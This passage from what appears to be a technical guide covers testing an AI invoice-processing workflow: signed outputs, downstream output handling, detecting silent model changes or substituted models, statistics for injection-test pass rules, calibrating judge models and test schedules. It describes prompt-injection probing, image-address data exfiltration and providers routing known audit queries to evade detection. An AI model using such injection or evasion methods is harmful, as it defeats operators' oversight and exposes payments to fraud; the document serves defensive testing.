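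In test 8, for example, the payment software might read the point in "1.250,00" as a decimal mark. The supplier would then receive 1.25 euros, and the hashes would not match. Comparing the day's total before and after the transfer would also reveal this error, but not two errors that cancel each other out.

A plain hash catches accidents. It doesn't stop an employee who changes an amount and can also replace the stored hash. For that, the boundary program needs to sign the values with a secret key that no other program or person can use. The payment system checks the signature before it accepts a request. Testers can try four attacks in the copy:

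- They change an amount between the boundary and the payment system.
- They change an amount and recalculate the hash.
- They attach one invoice's valid signature to another invoice.
- They send the same signed request twice.

The payment system should refuse all four. It will accept the third if the signature does not cover the invoice number, and the fourth if it keeps no record of the requests it has already processed. Employees still need a way to correct a misread amount, so the tester also corrects one and checks that the workflow accepts the correction and records who made it.

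The tester also compares the amount, supplier and account on the approval screen with the signed values, because the screen might round an amount or cut off a long supplier name.

Hashes and signatures prove only that nothing changed after the boundary. If the model misreads 1,250 euros as 1,520, the wrong number will reach the ledger with a valid signature. Hashes and signatures also can't detect changes made before the boundary, for instance by an intermediary that passes requests between the company and the model's provider.

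### Software that reads the output

Suppliers write much of the text that the model extracts, so software that receives this text should treat it as untrusted, like anything a stranger types into a public web form. The AISVS requires this and mentions parameterised queries, which pass a value to a database separately from the command. Google's *Controls*, a list of security measures for AI systems, recommends blocking, neutralising or cleaning insecure output before it reaches applications or users. The Secure Controls Framework's *Agent Output Integrity & Verification* (2026) calls for content scanning, and for human approval "where appropriate". This control is too vague to test until the company lists each program that reads the output and what the text must not make that program do.

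AppSec Labs' *Output Handling and Downstream Trust*, a security-testing firm's catalogue of tests, recommends testing the software that reads the output instead of the model. It also recommends testing each place where the output appears, because a chat window may display text safely while an exported document does not. The company can use harmless values in these tests.

| Program that reads the output | Test value | Sign of failure |
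|---|---|---|
| Approval screen | A supplier name with web formatting code for bold text | The name appears in bold |
| Approval screen | A payment note that refers to an image on the company's test server | The server receives a request when the page opens |
| Accounting database | The supplier name O'Brien | An error or a damaged record |
| Spreadsheet export | A payment note in the form of a formula that adds two numbers | The cell shows the sum |
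| Log viewer | The supplier name with bold code, some days later | The name appears in bold |

The image test matters because an attacker can put stolen information into an image's address, and a browser that automatically fetches the image sends that information out. The log viewer needs its own test because text that one program stored safely can do harm when another displays it.

In the copy, the tester writes these values straight into the extracted fields, so the result does not depend on whether the model reproduces them. The tester should then run one invoice for each value through the whole workflow to find out whether an outsider's text can reach those fields. The program should always display the characters unchanged. Deleting suspicious characters is a poor solution, since O'Brien would become OBrien and no longer match the supplier file.

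Text can be harmless to software and still mislead a person. A false payment note that reads "Finance has verified this account" will display correctly and may persuade the approver. AppSec Labs has a separate test for this weakness, in which the tester steers the model to a confident wrong answer and tracks what happens next. AppSec Labs also notes that model output can spread to support tickets, notifications, analytics and logs, which belong on the company's list of output consumers.

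### The approved model and configuration

The company can check its own part of the configuration with the nightly program that compares the live payment limit with the approved one. The program can also compare a hash of the prompt, the model settings, the model's name and the list of tools with the approved versions. The provider's part is harder to check because providers can update a model without telling customers.

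Asking a model what it is does not help much. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models gave at most their family name and developer. They answered questions about their size or numerical precision correctly less than 5 percent of the time. A hidden instruction telling a model that it was Meta's LLaMA usually changed its answer. The researchers also trained classifiers to distinguish a model's writing from that of its quantised version, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save money. The classifiers did no better than chance.

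### What Anthropic's evaluations missed

Providers can also degrade a model by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and September that year. The first began on 5 August and initially sent about 0.8 percent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on 31 August. From 25 August, a second bug sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. A third, in the software that selects each word, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and possibly other models.

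Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the degradation. It says this was partly because the evaluations were noisy and Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Users' complaints were confusing because each bug had different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic fixed the routing error on 4 September and finished rolling out the fix to other platforms two weeks later. It also said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

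The company's daily reference set would also have had trouble detecting the bug. With 0.8 percent of requests misrouted, one or two of the 200 test invoices would have been affected each day. If one in ten misrouted invoices came out wrong, that would add about one error every six days, which nobody would notice. At 16 percent, it would add about three errors a day. Misrouting also varied widely by platform, peaking at 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform and staying below 0.0004 percent on Google's. The reference set therefore has to use the same platform and account as the real invoices.

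### Fixed queries that reveal a change

To detect small changes, researchers repeat very simple queries and compare the answers statistically. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* sends the letter "x" and requests one token, the unit of text that models produce. Before choosing a token, a model assigns a probability to each possible one, and some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. These values vary slightly between requests, so the method compares averages. In hourly monitoring, the researchers compared each 24-sample window with the next and flagged a change when the difference exceeded a fixed minimum and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

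The researchers found 37 suspected changes, 34 in models whose weights are public. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two earlier methods. The main limitation is that only 23 percent of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, returned these probabilities.

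Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect changes to a model using only the text of its answers. They use border inputs, which are prompts for which two answers are almost equally likely. At temperature zero, the model sometimes gives one answer and sometimes the other, but even a tiny change to the model tends to make it always give the same one. To find border inputs, they send random short prompts three times each and keep those that produce more than one answer. They record 50 answers to each of five border inputs as a reference, then collect three more answers to each at every later check.

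If a prompt has two equally likely answers, an unchanged model will still give the same answer three times in a row a quarter of the time. Testing with one prompt would therefore often raise false alarms, but all five prompts would repeat their answers by chance in only about one in 1,000 checks. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight changes, counting only differences that lasted at least four days. One matched a provider's public notice that it had redirected requests for one model to a different model. Hourly checks would have cost about 52 cents per endpoint per year.

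Both methods can detect changes as small as a single step of further training, but they can't show what changed or whether it matters. New graphics chips in the provider's data centre might trigger an alert even if every invoice comes out the same.

### Substituted models

A company that buys model access through an intermediary may also get a cheaper model than the one it pays for. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, audited unofficial resellers, whose services they had traced to 187 academic papers. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed a test of the model's identity. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82 percent through the official service and about 37 percent through the three resellers they tested. The researchers caution that failing such an identity test supports a suspicion of substitution but does not prove it. Their findings do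 not extend to official cloud platforms or to intermediaries that disclose their routing.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, identify a model by asking it to pick at random from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models pick some options more often than others, and the pattern differs between models. An audit asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the answers with a stored reference of 1,000 answers per question.

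For example, suppose that on the day of approval a model chose blue 600 times, green 300 and red 100. Today, in 50 attempts, it chose blue 18 times, green 22 and red 10. If the model had not changed, the combined answers from both days give expected counts for today of about 29, 15 and 5. The chi-squared test squares each gap between the actual and expected counts, divides it by the expected count and adds up the results for both days. The total here is 12.2, and an unchanged model would produce a total at least that high in only about 2 of 1,000 audits. Miao and colleagues then combine the results of the five questions so that one strong signal can outweigh several weak ones.

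They tested all 240 combinations of a claimed model and a substitute among 16 models, and the evidence distinguished honest service from substitution every time. For the four models they studied in more detail, the audit reached the right verdict more than 99.5 percent of the time, at a cost of 0.3 to 4.8 cents. However, harmless changes also caused false alarms. When given instructions such as a request for lowercase answers, one model passed at most 1 percent of audits, although it was still the right model. The company should therefore send these questions with fixed settings and without the invoice prompt, so that its own edits do not cause alarms. At the usual 5 percent significance level, a daily audit would also raise about 18 false alarms a year.

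An intermediary that substitutes the model in only some requests is harder to catch. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, runs a copy of the claimed model and scores how improbable each answer is under that copy. An honest provider's settings tend to shift all the scores together, while a substitute adds a few answers that remain very improbable. The method corrects for the shared shift, then counts the outliers.

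When a substitute model answered 10 percent of 200 requests, the method caught the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In the other three settings, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, and the detection rates were 33, 42 and 0 percent. The highest false-alarm rate for an honest provider was 6.9 percent. Two earlier tests detected nothing at that rate of substitution once the researchers had calibrated them to tolerate the same honest variation. The method needs the model's weights, so a company can't use it on closed models such as Claude or GPT.

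All methods that rely on fixed queries are also vulnerable to a dishonest provider, which, as Cai and colleagues describe, could recognise known test questions and send only those to the real model. This is a good reason to keep the questions private and change some of them regularly. The reference invoices are harder to single out because they resemble the rest of the company's traffic.

### Reading an alarm with the reference set

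When the fixed queries signal a change, the reference set can show whether the change affects invoices. *RADE* proposes measuring drift as the share of requests for which the old and new versions choose a different outcome. If the workflow paid, held or escalated each of the 200 invoices yesterday and decides differently on six today, the drift is 3 percent. *RADE* treats these six as cases to inspect, because the new decisions may be better. The company should first measure how much decisions vary between two runs of the same version.

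The drift measure misses changes within an outcome. If the model extracted 1,200 euros yesterday and 1,000 today, and the workflow paid both times, the measured drift is zero. *RADE* therefore recommends combining this measure with a correctness score, which the table of fields provides.

*PRISM* (2026), a system for maintaining the prompts of customer-service chatbots, reruns its full test suite every day against the prompt in use, so it can detect a change in the model's behaviour within 24 hours. If a test that used to pass fails, the system writes a repaired prompt and gives it to an operator for review. The repair can restore the results, but a company that only repairs the prompt may never learn that its provider replaced the model. *Test Before You Deploy* recommends gates that block an update until it passes the company's tests. These gates work if the company controls when it adopts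 a new version, but they can't block updates that the provider makes without notice.

Results on the reference set can also get worse while results on the fixed queries stay the same. The cause is then probably outside the model, in another part of the workflow such as the software that turns scans into text. The breakdown by document type shows where to look. If only the results for scans got worse, the company should examine that software before blaming the model.

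## Deciding whether a result is a pass

A test that depends on a model can pass in one run and fail in the next although nothing in the system has changed, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes. Even ten runs may not be enough, because a planted instruction that works 5 percent of the time has a 60 percent chance of not working in any of them. The company needs enough attempts to tell whether the instruction's success rate is acceptable.

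### What a clean run proves

Suppose the company makes 300 injection attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all 300 fail with probability (1 − p)^300. That probability falls to 5 percent when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1 percent. A workflow with a higher success rate would block all 300 attempts less than one time in twenty, so about 1 percent is the 95 percent upper bound on p. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same bound.

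Attempts are independent if the result of one does not help predict the result of another. If the 300 attempts are 30 probes run ten times each, and every run of a probe gives the same result, the company has only 30 independent results. The upper bound is then 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5 percent.

| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound if all attempts are independent | Upper bound if each probe ran ten times and its runs always agree |
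|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 95% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 39% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Both columns also assume that real attackers will send something like the probes. The software developer Willison (2026) discusses an email agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 that withstood 6,000 injection attempts. If the attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.05 percent. Willison still advises against using such an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage, because 6,000 failed attempts don't guarantee that someone else's will fail.

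### How far the runs of a probe agree

In most workflows, repeated runs of the same probe agree some of the time. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) measures this agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 0 when repeated attempts at the same problem are independent and 1 when they always agree. If each probe runs m times and the correlation is ρ, n attempts in total are as informative as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent attempts.

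In the company's 300 injection probes, nine attempts succeeded, or 3 percent. If the attempts were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval would be 1.6 to 5.6 percent. (All intervals here use Wilson's formula, a standard method that works reasonably well for small counts.) But the company tried each of 100 combinations of probe type and channel three times, and two combinations that worked every time account for six of the nine successes. The correlation between attempts at the same combination is about 0.66, so the 300 attempts are equivalent to about 129 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 1.2 and 7.6 percent.

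A clean run can't reveal whether attack attempts are correlated, because 300 failed attempts look the same whether they are independent or not. Unless earlier runs of similar probes show how much the results vary, the company should count probes instead of attempts.

*Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, deals with the same problem by resampling whole cases. A program repeatedly draws cases at random, keeping all the runs of each case together, and recalculates the rate each time. The spread of these rates gives the interval. This method also fails when the observed rate is zero, because every resample then gives a rate of zero.

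*Cortex* also separates the rate over all attempts from the average of the rates per case. These differ when some cases run more often than others. Suppose a tester reruns the two reliable combinations 20 more times each to confirm them, and every run succeeds. The rate over all attempts rises from 3 to 14 percent even though the workflow hasn't changed, while the average per combination stays at 3 percent. The company should therefore use the average per combination or leave confirmation runs out of the count.

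Whether to add runs or probes depends on what the tester wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., NIST, 2026) separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. According to NIST's announcement, *New Report*, two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population. More runs of its 20 probe types will help the invoice company learn whether a new prompt made those probes more effective, but to learn how often attacks of this kind succeed, it mostly needs more probe types.

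Keller and colleagues also use a statistical model to split the variation in results into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. The models they tested averaged about 83 percent on two groups of tasks, word problems about tables and judgements of logical validity. On the table problems, the models were more consistent on each question, but some questions were much harder than others. On the logic questions, they were less consistent on each question, but the questions were closer in difficulty. An invoice workflow with the first pattern has particular weaknesses that the company can find and fix, while one with the second is unreliable on nearly everything.

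### Many attempts by one attacker

An attacker who fails can try again. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A 1 percent chance of success per attempt becomes a 63 percent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives this formula and cautions that it may not hold for attacks that adapt or requests that differ in difficulty.

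Vendors' published results provide a check on the formula. The table compares the measured rates with those the formula predicts from the single-attempt rates that Schneier, The Decoder and VentureBeat reported for Claude models.

| Model and test | Attempts | Rate for one attempt | Formula's prediction | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, indirect-injection benchmark | 15 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
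| Opus 4.8, indirect-injection benchmark | 15 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 10 | 4.7% | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 100 | 4.7% | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 17.8% | almost 100% | 78.6% |

The prediction is too high in every row, probably because scenarios differ in difficulty. Attacks on the easy ones succeed within the first few attempts, and further attempts go into scenarios where attacks rarely or never succeed.

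*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models each request as having its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. If the average rate is 1 percent and the correlation between attempts at the same request is 0.1, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 21 percent. It would be 63 percent if the attempts were independent.

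Attackers who learn from their failures raise the success rate instead. Neither formula would have predicted the jump from 11 to 81 percent when CAISI and its British partner wrote new attacks for one model. The company should therefore measure the success of repeated and adaptive attacks directly. *Cortex* counts an adaptive attack as one trial, however many attempts it takes. If the company gives its adaptive tester 50 attempts at each of ten combinations of channel and goal, it has ten results, not 500. Three successes out of ten are compatible with any rate between about 11 and 60 percent.

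### Comparing two versions

After a model update, the company wants to know whether the attack success rate has risen from 2 to 5 percent. The usual formula for the number of attempts per version is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.95) / 0.03²

The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent. The 0.84 gives the test an 80 percent chance (its power) of detecting the difference if it is real. The second bracket reflects how much the results vary by chance, and 0.03 is the difference between the two rates. The formula gives about 585 attempts per version.

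The number of attempts needed depends heavily on the size of the difference. Distinguishing a rate of 2 percent from 10 percent takes about 135 attempts per version, while distinguishing 2 percent from 3 percent takes about 3,800. With only 300 attempts per version, the company would detect a rise from 2 to 5 percent about half the time. If its runs agree with each other as much as they did in the first 300 probes, it needs about 1,360 attempts per version, instead of 585, to detect that rise reliably.

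*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for regression tests of AI agents, uses a one-sided form of the formula, which tests only whether the new version is worse. That replaces 1.96 with 1.645 and lowers the required sample size from 585 to about 461. *AgentAssay* also requires the drop to exceed a minimum size before the test fails, because a very large test will detect differences too small to matter.

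Another way to save attempts is to stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Bhardwaj adapts a sequential test by the statistician Abraham Wald, which keeps a running score. To decide whether a single version's rate is 2 or 5 percent, with the same error limits, the test adds 0.92 to the score for each successful attack and subtracts 0.03 for each failed one. The company accepts the lower rate if the score falls to −1.56 and the higher one if it rises to 2.77. It would accept the lower rate after 51 attempts without a success, and the higher rate if four of the first 30 attempts succeeded. On average, the test takes 110 to 120 attempts, compared with about 190 for a test of fixed length.

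The score still assumes independent attempts, so the company should vary the probes instead of repeating one. The company also has to follow the stopping rule, because a team that keeps checking an ordinary significance test and stops when it sees a difference will raise false alarms much more than 5 percent of the time.

Testing each probe type separately also raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent tests at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent when nothing has changed. Bhardwaj uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its limit. The correction makes small changes in a single probe type harder to detect, but a large change, such as a probe that failed 30 times on the old version and succeeds eight times out of ten on the new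 one, will still stand out.

### When a model judges the results

Ordinary software can't check whether the model's summary of a large invoice would mislead the employee who approves the invoice. The company could have people read every summary, or use another model to judge them.

Such a judge makes two kinds of error. Its sensitivity is the share of misleading summaries that it flags, and its specificity is the share of accurate summaries that it passes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out how these combine. The rate that the judge reports is the true rate times the sensitivity, plus the share of accurate summaries times the judge's false-alarm rate. Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

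true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge flags 4 percent of summaries, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, the estimated share of misleading summaries is (0.04 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02), or 2.3 percent. Out of 1,000 summaries, the judge flags 40, of which about 20 are misleading and 20 are false alarms. It misses two or three misleading ones.

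The correction works only if the judge does better than guessing (*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, 2026). It also can't help when the judge flags nothing, because the formula then gives zero or a negative number whatever the true rate is. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders in multi-turn conversations. In one batch of 100, the automatic check flagged none, while people who read the transcripts confirmed 23 defects.

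The judge in this system had noticed many of the problems, and wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. But it could only score intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of the 114 notes about orders and confirmations under brand voice. The check that could block a release didn't use these scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. A company should therefore run its check on a known defect of each kind and see whether the final verdict changes.

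### Calibrating the judge

To calibrate the judge, the company has people label a sample of summaries without seeing the judge's verdicts, then counts how often the judge agrees with them. A best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of government bodies, recommends checking automated scoring against human judgement on a representative sample. The document doesn't cover attack testing or interpreting results, but the advice applies to both.

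Two people should label each summary, because people miss defects too. Two annotators independently read 80 conversations with the ordering agent and agreed in 72 cases on whether the conversation had a defect. One flagged 15 conversations and the other flagged nine. In seven of the eight disagreements, one annotator had missed a real defect.

The number of labels depends on how precise the estimate needs to be. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, suggest a pilot with ten human-labelled examples of each kind, then more of whichever kind adds most to the uncertainty. In one of their examples, with a specificity of 0.7, a sensitivity of 0.9 and an observed rate of 30 percent, an interval narrower than ten percentage points takes about 200 labelled examples.

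Estimating the rate of rare failures requires more precision, especially in the judge's specificity, the share of accurate summaries it passes. Suppose the judge flags 12 of 300 summaries, and in calibration it passed 98 of 100 accurate summaries and caught 45 of 50 misleading ones. The estimated true rate of misleading summaries is 2.3 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 0 to about 6.4 percent by Lee and colleagues' formula. If the specificity were 0.96 instead of 0.98, the estimate would fall to zero, and if it were 0.99, the estimate would rise to 3.4 percent. At such low rates, it is cheaper and more accurate for an employee to read all 12 flagged summaries, plus a random sample of the others to look for misses.

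A judge model's measured error rates may not hold for other material. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers (2026)* used 164 labelled pairs of review comments to calibrate GPT-5.4 as a judge of whether two comments make a similar point. GPT-5.4 identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and correctly rejected 91 of the other 94. None of the labelled pairs consisted of two human-written comments, so the study had to assume that the error rates were the same for such pairs.

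Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows what can go wrong with such an assumption. Fiedler measures a judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, the number the correction divides by. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. In one comparison, using a single calibration for two models produced a confident result in favour of the less accurate model. The invoice company should therefore recalibrate the judge whenever it changes the model that writes the summaries.

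The company should also ask the judge for yes-or-no verdicts instead of severity scores. When Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft Research had other models review their judges' decisions, the reviewers mostly agreed on whether a test had failed, but agreed less on how serious the risk was.

### Setting the limit before the run

The company should write down the pass rule before it sees any results, as with the claim and the deciding observation. The rule covers how many attempts to make, how to count repeated runs, the highest acceptable failure rate, and what happens if the result is unclear.

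Bhardwaj passes a test if the whole confidence interval is on the right side of the limit, fails it if the whole interval is on the wrong side, and otherwise calls it inconclusive. In one of Bhardwaj's examples, an agent has to succeed at least 85 percent of the time and succeeds in 90 percent of its runs. The result is inconclusive after 50 runs and after 100, and becomes a pass only at 200. The company should not treat an inconclusive result as a pass, because then the easiest way to pass would be to do fewer runs.

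The limit should depend on how much harm a successful attack would do. Suppose the company receives 50 hostile invoices a month, or 600 a year, and can accept one successful attack a year. The limit is then about 0.17 percent, and it would take about 1,800 independent attempts without a success to show that the workflow meets it. Few companies can write 1,800 different probes every month, so when the harm is that serious, the company needs ordinary software, such as the bank-account check, to protect it.

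Zero tolerance makes sense for those software controls, where a single reproducible miss is a defect. In tests that depend on a model, a zero-tolerance rule rewards teams for testing less. Under that rule, a workflow with a true attack success rate of 0.5 percent passes a 50-attempt test 78 percent of the time and a 500-attempt test 8 percent of the time.

### COSO's tolerance ranges

COSO expects companies to set tolerances for generative AI on several measures, such as task accuracy, data leakage, bias, explainability, cybersecurity and how fast the model changes. Researchers at Princeton University similarly argued that accuracy is necessary but not enough, drawing on more than 500 test runs of 14 models and twelve measures of reliability. They were commenting on a NIST draft about good practice in testing language models, which NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark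 Evaluations*.

Ranges prevent many false alarms. Suppose the model misreads 5 percent of the amounts in the 200 daily reference invoices, and the errors fall at random. It would average 10 errors a day, but would often make as few as 5 or as many as 15. If the test required each day's result to be no worse than the previous day's, it would fail on almost half of all days, and staff would soon ignore it.

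But an acceptable range can also hide failures. If the company tolerated an attack success rate of up to 5 percent, its measured 3 percent would fall within the range, even though two types of probe worked every time through the stored notes.

A slow decline can stay within the accepted range, so each result also needs comparing with an older baseline. In COSO's example, a company retrains or rolls back a forecasting model when its error exceeds the tolerance for two periods in a row. Waiting for the second period filters out chance results, which is reasonable for a forecast, but a workflow that pays bills could lose money for another month while the company waits.

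Ranges therefore suit errors that the company can correct and that vary by chance, such as a misread amount. They don't suit events that must never happen. A good score on one measure also should not make up for a bad one on another. Under Bhardwaj's rule, a test suite fails if any test in it fails. The table applies this to the invoice workflow's results, with limits the company might have set in advance.

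| Measure | Limit | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes that pay an account missing from the supplier file | None | Two of four | Fail |
| Attack success rate over all channels | At most 5% | 3%, interval 1.2 to 7.6% | Inconclusive |
| Probe types that succeed in every run through a channel | None | Two, both through the stored notes | Fail |
| Clean invoices that the workflow handles correctly | At least 90% | 59 of 60, interval 91 to 99.7% | Pass |
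| Wrong amounts on digital PDFs | At most 2% | 1 of 100, interval 0.2 to 5.4% | Inconclusive |

The workflow fails, and the company knows which two faults to repair first. The test in the last row also needs more invoices, because its interval corresponds to between 16 and 490 wrong amounts in a month of 9,000 digital PDFs.

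## How often to run each test

A test shows how the workflow behaved on the day of the test. If a control stops working the next morning, the company pays invoices without it until a later test finds the fault. The number of invoices paid in the meantime depends on how often the test runs.

### Changes, the calendar and continuous checks

A company can run a test whenever somebody changes the workflow, at set intervals, or on every invoice. Tests run after a change can catch faults before they affect a real invoice, but only if the company knows about the change. Scheduled tests also catch the effects of a provider's silent update or a setting that an engineer changed without telling anyone, though only after a delay. Checks on every invoice have almost no delay, but they can cover only what a program can check without knowing the right answer.

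The company can rerun its regression suite of injection tests after each change to the model, the prompt or the filter. Adaptive tests are better run on a regular schedule, because attackers invent new methods even when the company changes nothing. Continuous checks can't measure the attack success rate, because real invoices aren't labelled as hostile or honest.

Bypass tests mostly cover ordinary software, so their results hold until something changes. Running them on every change would be enough if the company always knew what had changed. But nobody noticed for eleven days that the approval step was off, so the company also needs a quick check every night. The company can also continuously compare payments with the control's logged decisions.

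Output integrity suits continuous checks best, because software can check the format, sums and hash of every invoice. Measuring accuracy requires the reference set and the hand-checked sample, which have to be scheduled.

People often call recurring tests "continuous", but FedRAMP (2026), the US government programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, prefers "persistent" for work that repeats in frequent cycles. The work can have gaps, as long as the provider plans them and always knows the current status. A nightly test is persistent in this sense.

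### What should trigger a test

AIUC's *Response to Consultation* lists changes that should prompt a reassessment. AIUC, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, certifies AI agents under its own standard, AIUC-1. It sent the response in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The table applies the main triggers to the invoice workflow.

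| Trigger | Example | Tests to run |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The provider retires the version that the company pinned | Injection suite, reference set |
| Prompt | An engineer rewords the instructions on tax | Injection suite, reference set |
| Tool | The model gains a web search for checking suppliers | New probes in search results, forbidden requests through the tool |
| Permission or limit | The company raises the payment limit to 7,500 euros | Forbidden payments by every route, amounts just above and below the limit |
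| Retrieval source | The model starts to read delivery notes | Probes in delivery notes, reference set |
| Filter | A new rule removes very small print | Injection suite, honest invoices |
| Vendor notice | The provider announces a move to new servers | Fixed queries that reveal model changes, reference set |
| New attack class | A security company reports a new way to disguise instructions | New probes of that kind in every channel |
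| Incident or near miss | A supplier reports a missing payment | Every test of the controls that the payment passed |

The company can test its own changes before release. It learns of the last three triggers from others, sometimes after the weakness already exists, so those tests should run the day it finds out. Vendors reliably send notices only if the contract requires them, and AIUC lists this duty among the things to document about a provider.

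AIUC recommends retesting only the controls a change affects, provided the company can show that the rest are unaffected. This saves a lot of work, but the company can misjudge what a change affects. An engineer who rewords the instructions on tax may also change how the model treats payment notes, where an attacker would put injected instructions. Running the whole suite on a regular schedule limits the damage from such mistakes.

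Some changes need new tests as well as reruns. Under FedRAMP's categories, existing automated checks can cover routine and "adaptive" changes with small adjustments, but "transformative" changes need an in-depth assessment. A reworded prompt is usually adaptive. Giving the model web search is transformative because it adds a channel that existing tests don't cover.

A company also needs a rule for which changes require formal approval. AIUC-1's example of a material change is a 10 percent shift in evaluation results. That threshold is far too loose for the invoice workflow, where a 10 percent fall in correctly read amounts would mean nearly 1,000 more wrong amounts a month.

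### What current texts require or advise

FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) sets the strictest intervals. It becomes mandatory for certified cloud services on 7 December 2026, with a grace period until 7 March 2027. FedRAMP certifications range from Class A, which gives the least assurance, to Class D. Under the newer type of certification, 20x, providers must check computer-based resources every seven days in Class B and every three days in Class C. They must check everything else, such as manual procedures, every three months. An earlier FedRAMP pilot, *Persistent Validation and Assessment*, used the same intervals. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) adds a yearly independent assessment for Classes B to D.

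AIUC-1 is voluntary, but companies must meet it to be certified. The July 2026 release requires outside experts to test the agent's outputs and tool calls at least every three months, and requires adversarial testing at least as often. According to *What is AIUC-1*, a guide from the consultancy CompliancePoint, the certificate lasts twelve months and stays valid only with technical testing at least every three months. AIUC runs those tests itself and discloses that it has a commercial interest in outside assurance.

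HITRUST, a US organisation that certifies companies' information security, sets a looser interval in its draft AI requirements, which call for security assessments at least once a year and before new models or new or significantly modified infrastructure go into service. The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, a voluntary catalogue, calls for independent assessments at least yearly and after significant changes. The accompanying *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) mostly recommend that companies that only buy AI services review the provider's assessment reports. Such a report can't show whether the invoice company's approval step is switched on, and AIUC likewise warns that a provider's certificate doesn't prove that a particular use is under control.

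Cloud vendors recommend test frequencies but do not require them. Microsoft's *Establish Recurring AI Red Teaming Validation Cadence* suggests red teaming high-risk agents quarterly and lower-risk ones every six months, with extra scans after a model upgrade or a new tool connection. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP05 Regular security assessments and red teaming* recommends automated scans on each deployment and on a schedule, plus human-led exercises at intervals that depend on risk. *Portal Walkthrough* (2026), an unofficial guide to testing agents built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, suggests monthly injection tests and quarterly attempts to extract sensitive data.

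NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53, lets each organisation choose its intervals. Its monitoring guide, SP 800-137 (2011), suggests basing them on factors such as how often a control changes, how important the system is and whether the control has known weaknesses. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025) describes a project to adapt the catalogue to AI, including agents, which is still in development. ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's term for AI.)

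| Text | Interval | After changes | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP, 20x | Automated checks every 7 days (Class B) or 3 days (Class C), other checks every 3 months, independent assessment yearly | Recommends automatic checks on samples of changed resources | Binding for certified cloud services |
| NIST SP 800-53 and SP 800-137 | The organisation decides | Check the affected controls | Binding for US federal agencies, advisory for others |
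| AIUC-1, July 2026 | At least every 3 months | Test before deploying changes that need approval | Contractual, for certificate holders |
| HITRUST, draft | At least yearly | Before new models and significantly changed infrastructure | Contractual, for companies that include AI security in their assessment |
| Cloud Security Alliance | At least yearly | Assess after significant changes | Advisory |
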